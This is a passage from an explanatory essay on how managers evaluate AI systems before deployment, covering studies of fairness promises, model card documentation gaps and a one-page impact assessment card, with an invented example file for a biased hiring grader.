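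A promise to make an AI system fairer can be just as reassuring. Cowgill and colleagues asked participants to answer again, assuming that a team would spend six months trying to make the AI fairer. In the first study, recommendations rose by about 0.27 standard deviations and the expected chance of a lawsuit or bad publicity fell by 0.61, although participants had no evidence that the work would succeed. A vendor with a biased grader could therefore gain support by announcing a fairness project, so a manager should ask for the results before approving the system.

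### What model cards leave out

A model card is a short document in which developers describe a model, its intended uses and its limitations. A manager could use it to decide whether to deploy the model, but developers often leave out the information the manager would need most.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards that developers published by October 2022 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. About 74% described how the developer trained the model, but only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. The evaluations tended to give one overall result, which can hide poor performance for a particular group.

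Smaller studies found similar gaps. In *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), fewer than 10% of the models examined had documentation that covered measuring or reducing ethical problems. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared ten model cards with ethical guidelines and found that developers concentrated on capabilities and reliability while neglecting explainability, fairness and users' autonomy.

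Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models to test whether better cards change behaviour. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models, but didn't clearly change for the other 26. More downloads don't necessarily mean better decisions. A useful card should discourage people from downloading a model that is unsuitable for them, and total downloads can't show whether that happened.

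### A one-page card and a long report

Length is also a problem. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page summary of an AI system's purpose, legal risk level, benefits, data and accuracy. It lists each risk with the measures against it and the people it affects, and shows where to report problems. They compared it with a longer impact assessment report on the same subjects.

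The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each used the card for one system and the report for another, then wrote an email recommending or opposing the system. One system recognised supermarket customers by their faces, and the other read number plates in a car park. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which document a participant had used, rated how well the emails justified their recommendations. The average rating was 3.33 out of 5 with the card and 2.12 with the report. Compliance experts also finished faster with the card, taking about seven and a half minutes instead of ten.

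Bogucka and colleagues gave emails higher scores for covering risks, benefits, data and safeguards. These are largely the headings on the card, so people could score well by following them in order. The experiment shows that busy readers can find more arguments in one organised page than in a long report. This is useful, but the researchers didn't measure whether the card changed anyone's verdict or led to better verdicts.

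The card also has no section for the process that the AI would replace. For the logistics company, a better one-page file might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | What the file would say about the grader | Why the manager needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Results by group | It recommends 30 of every 100 men who apply and 20 of every 100 women | An overall accuracy figure or risk score could hide the difference |
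| Current process | Managers working alone choose 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women | She can see whether refusing the grader would help women |
| Main cause | It deducts 12 points for long employment gaps, most of which are parental leave | She knows what to ask the vendor to change |
| Result of the repair | Without the deduction, it recommends 30 of every 100 men and 28 of every 100 women in a new test | She doesn't have to rely on a promise |
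| Limit | The women's rate must be at least 90% of the men's, and only the legal director can approve an exception | She can't dismiss the problem as "close enough" |

With this file, the manager could see that the original grader is worse for women than the current process, and that the repaired one is better and within the limit. With only a score of 25%, she would have known to refuse the first version, but not what to ask for instead. An explanation would help most in the entry on the main cause, because that entry describes a rule that affects every applicant with a long gap. She could act on it before the company rejected any of them.

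The experiments support some of these entries separately, but none tested a whole file. A company could test one by giving its managers files on several systems, including some they should approve and some they should refuse, and omitting the main cause from a random half of the files. It should count both the harmful systems that managers approve and the useful ones they refuse, because otherwise a manager who refuses everything would score as the most ethical.
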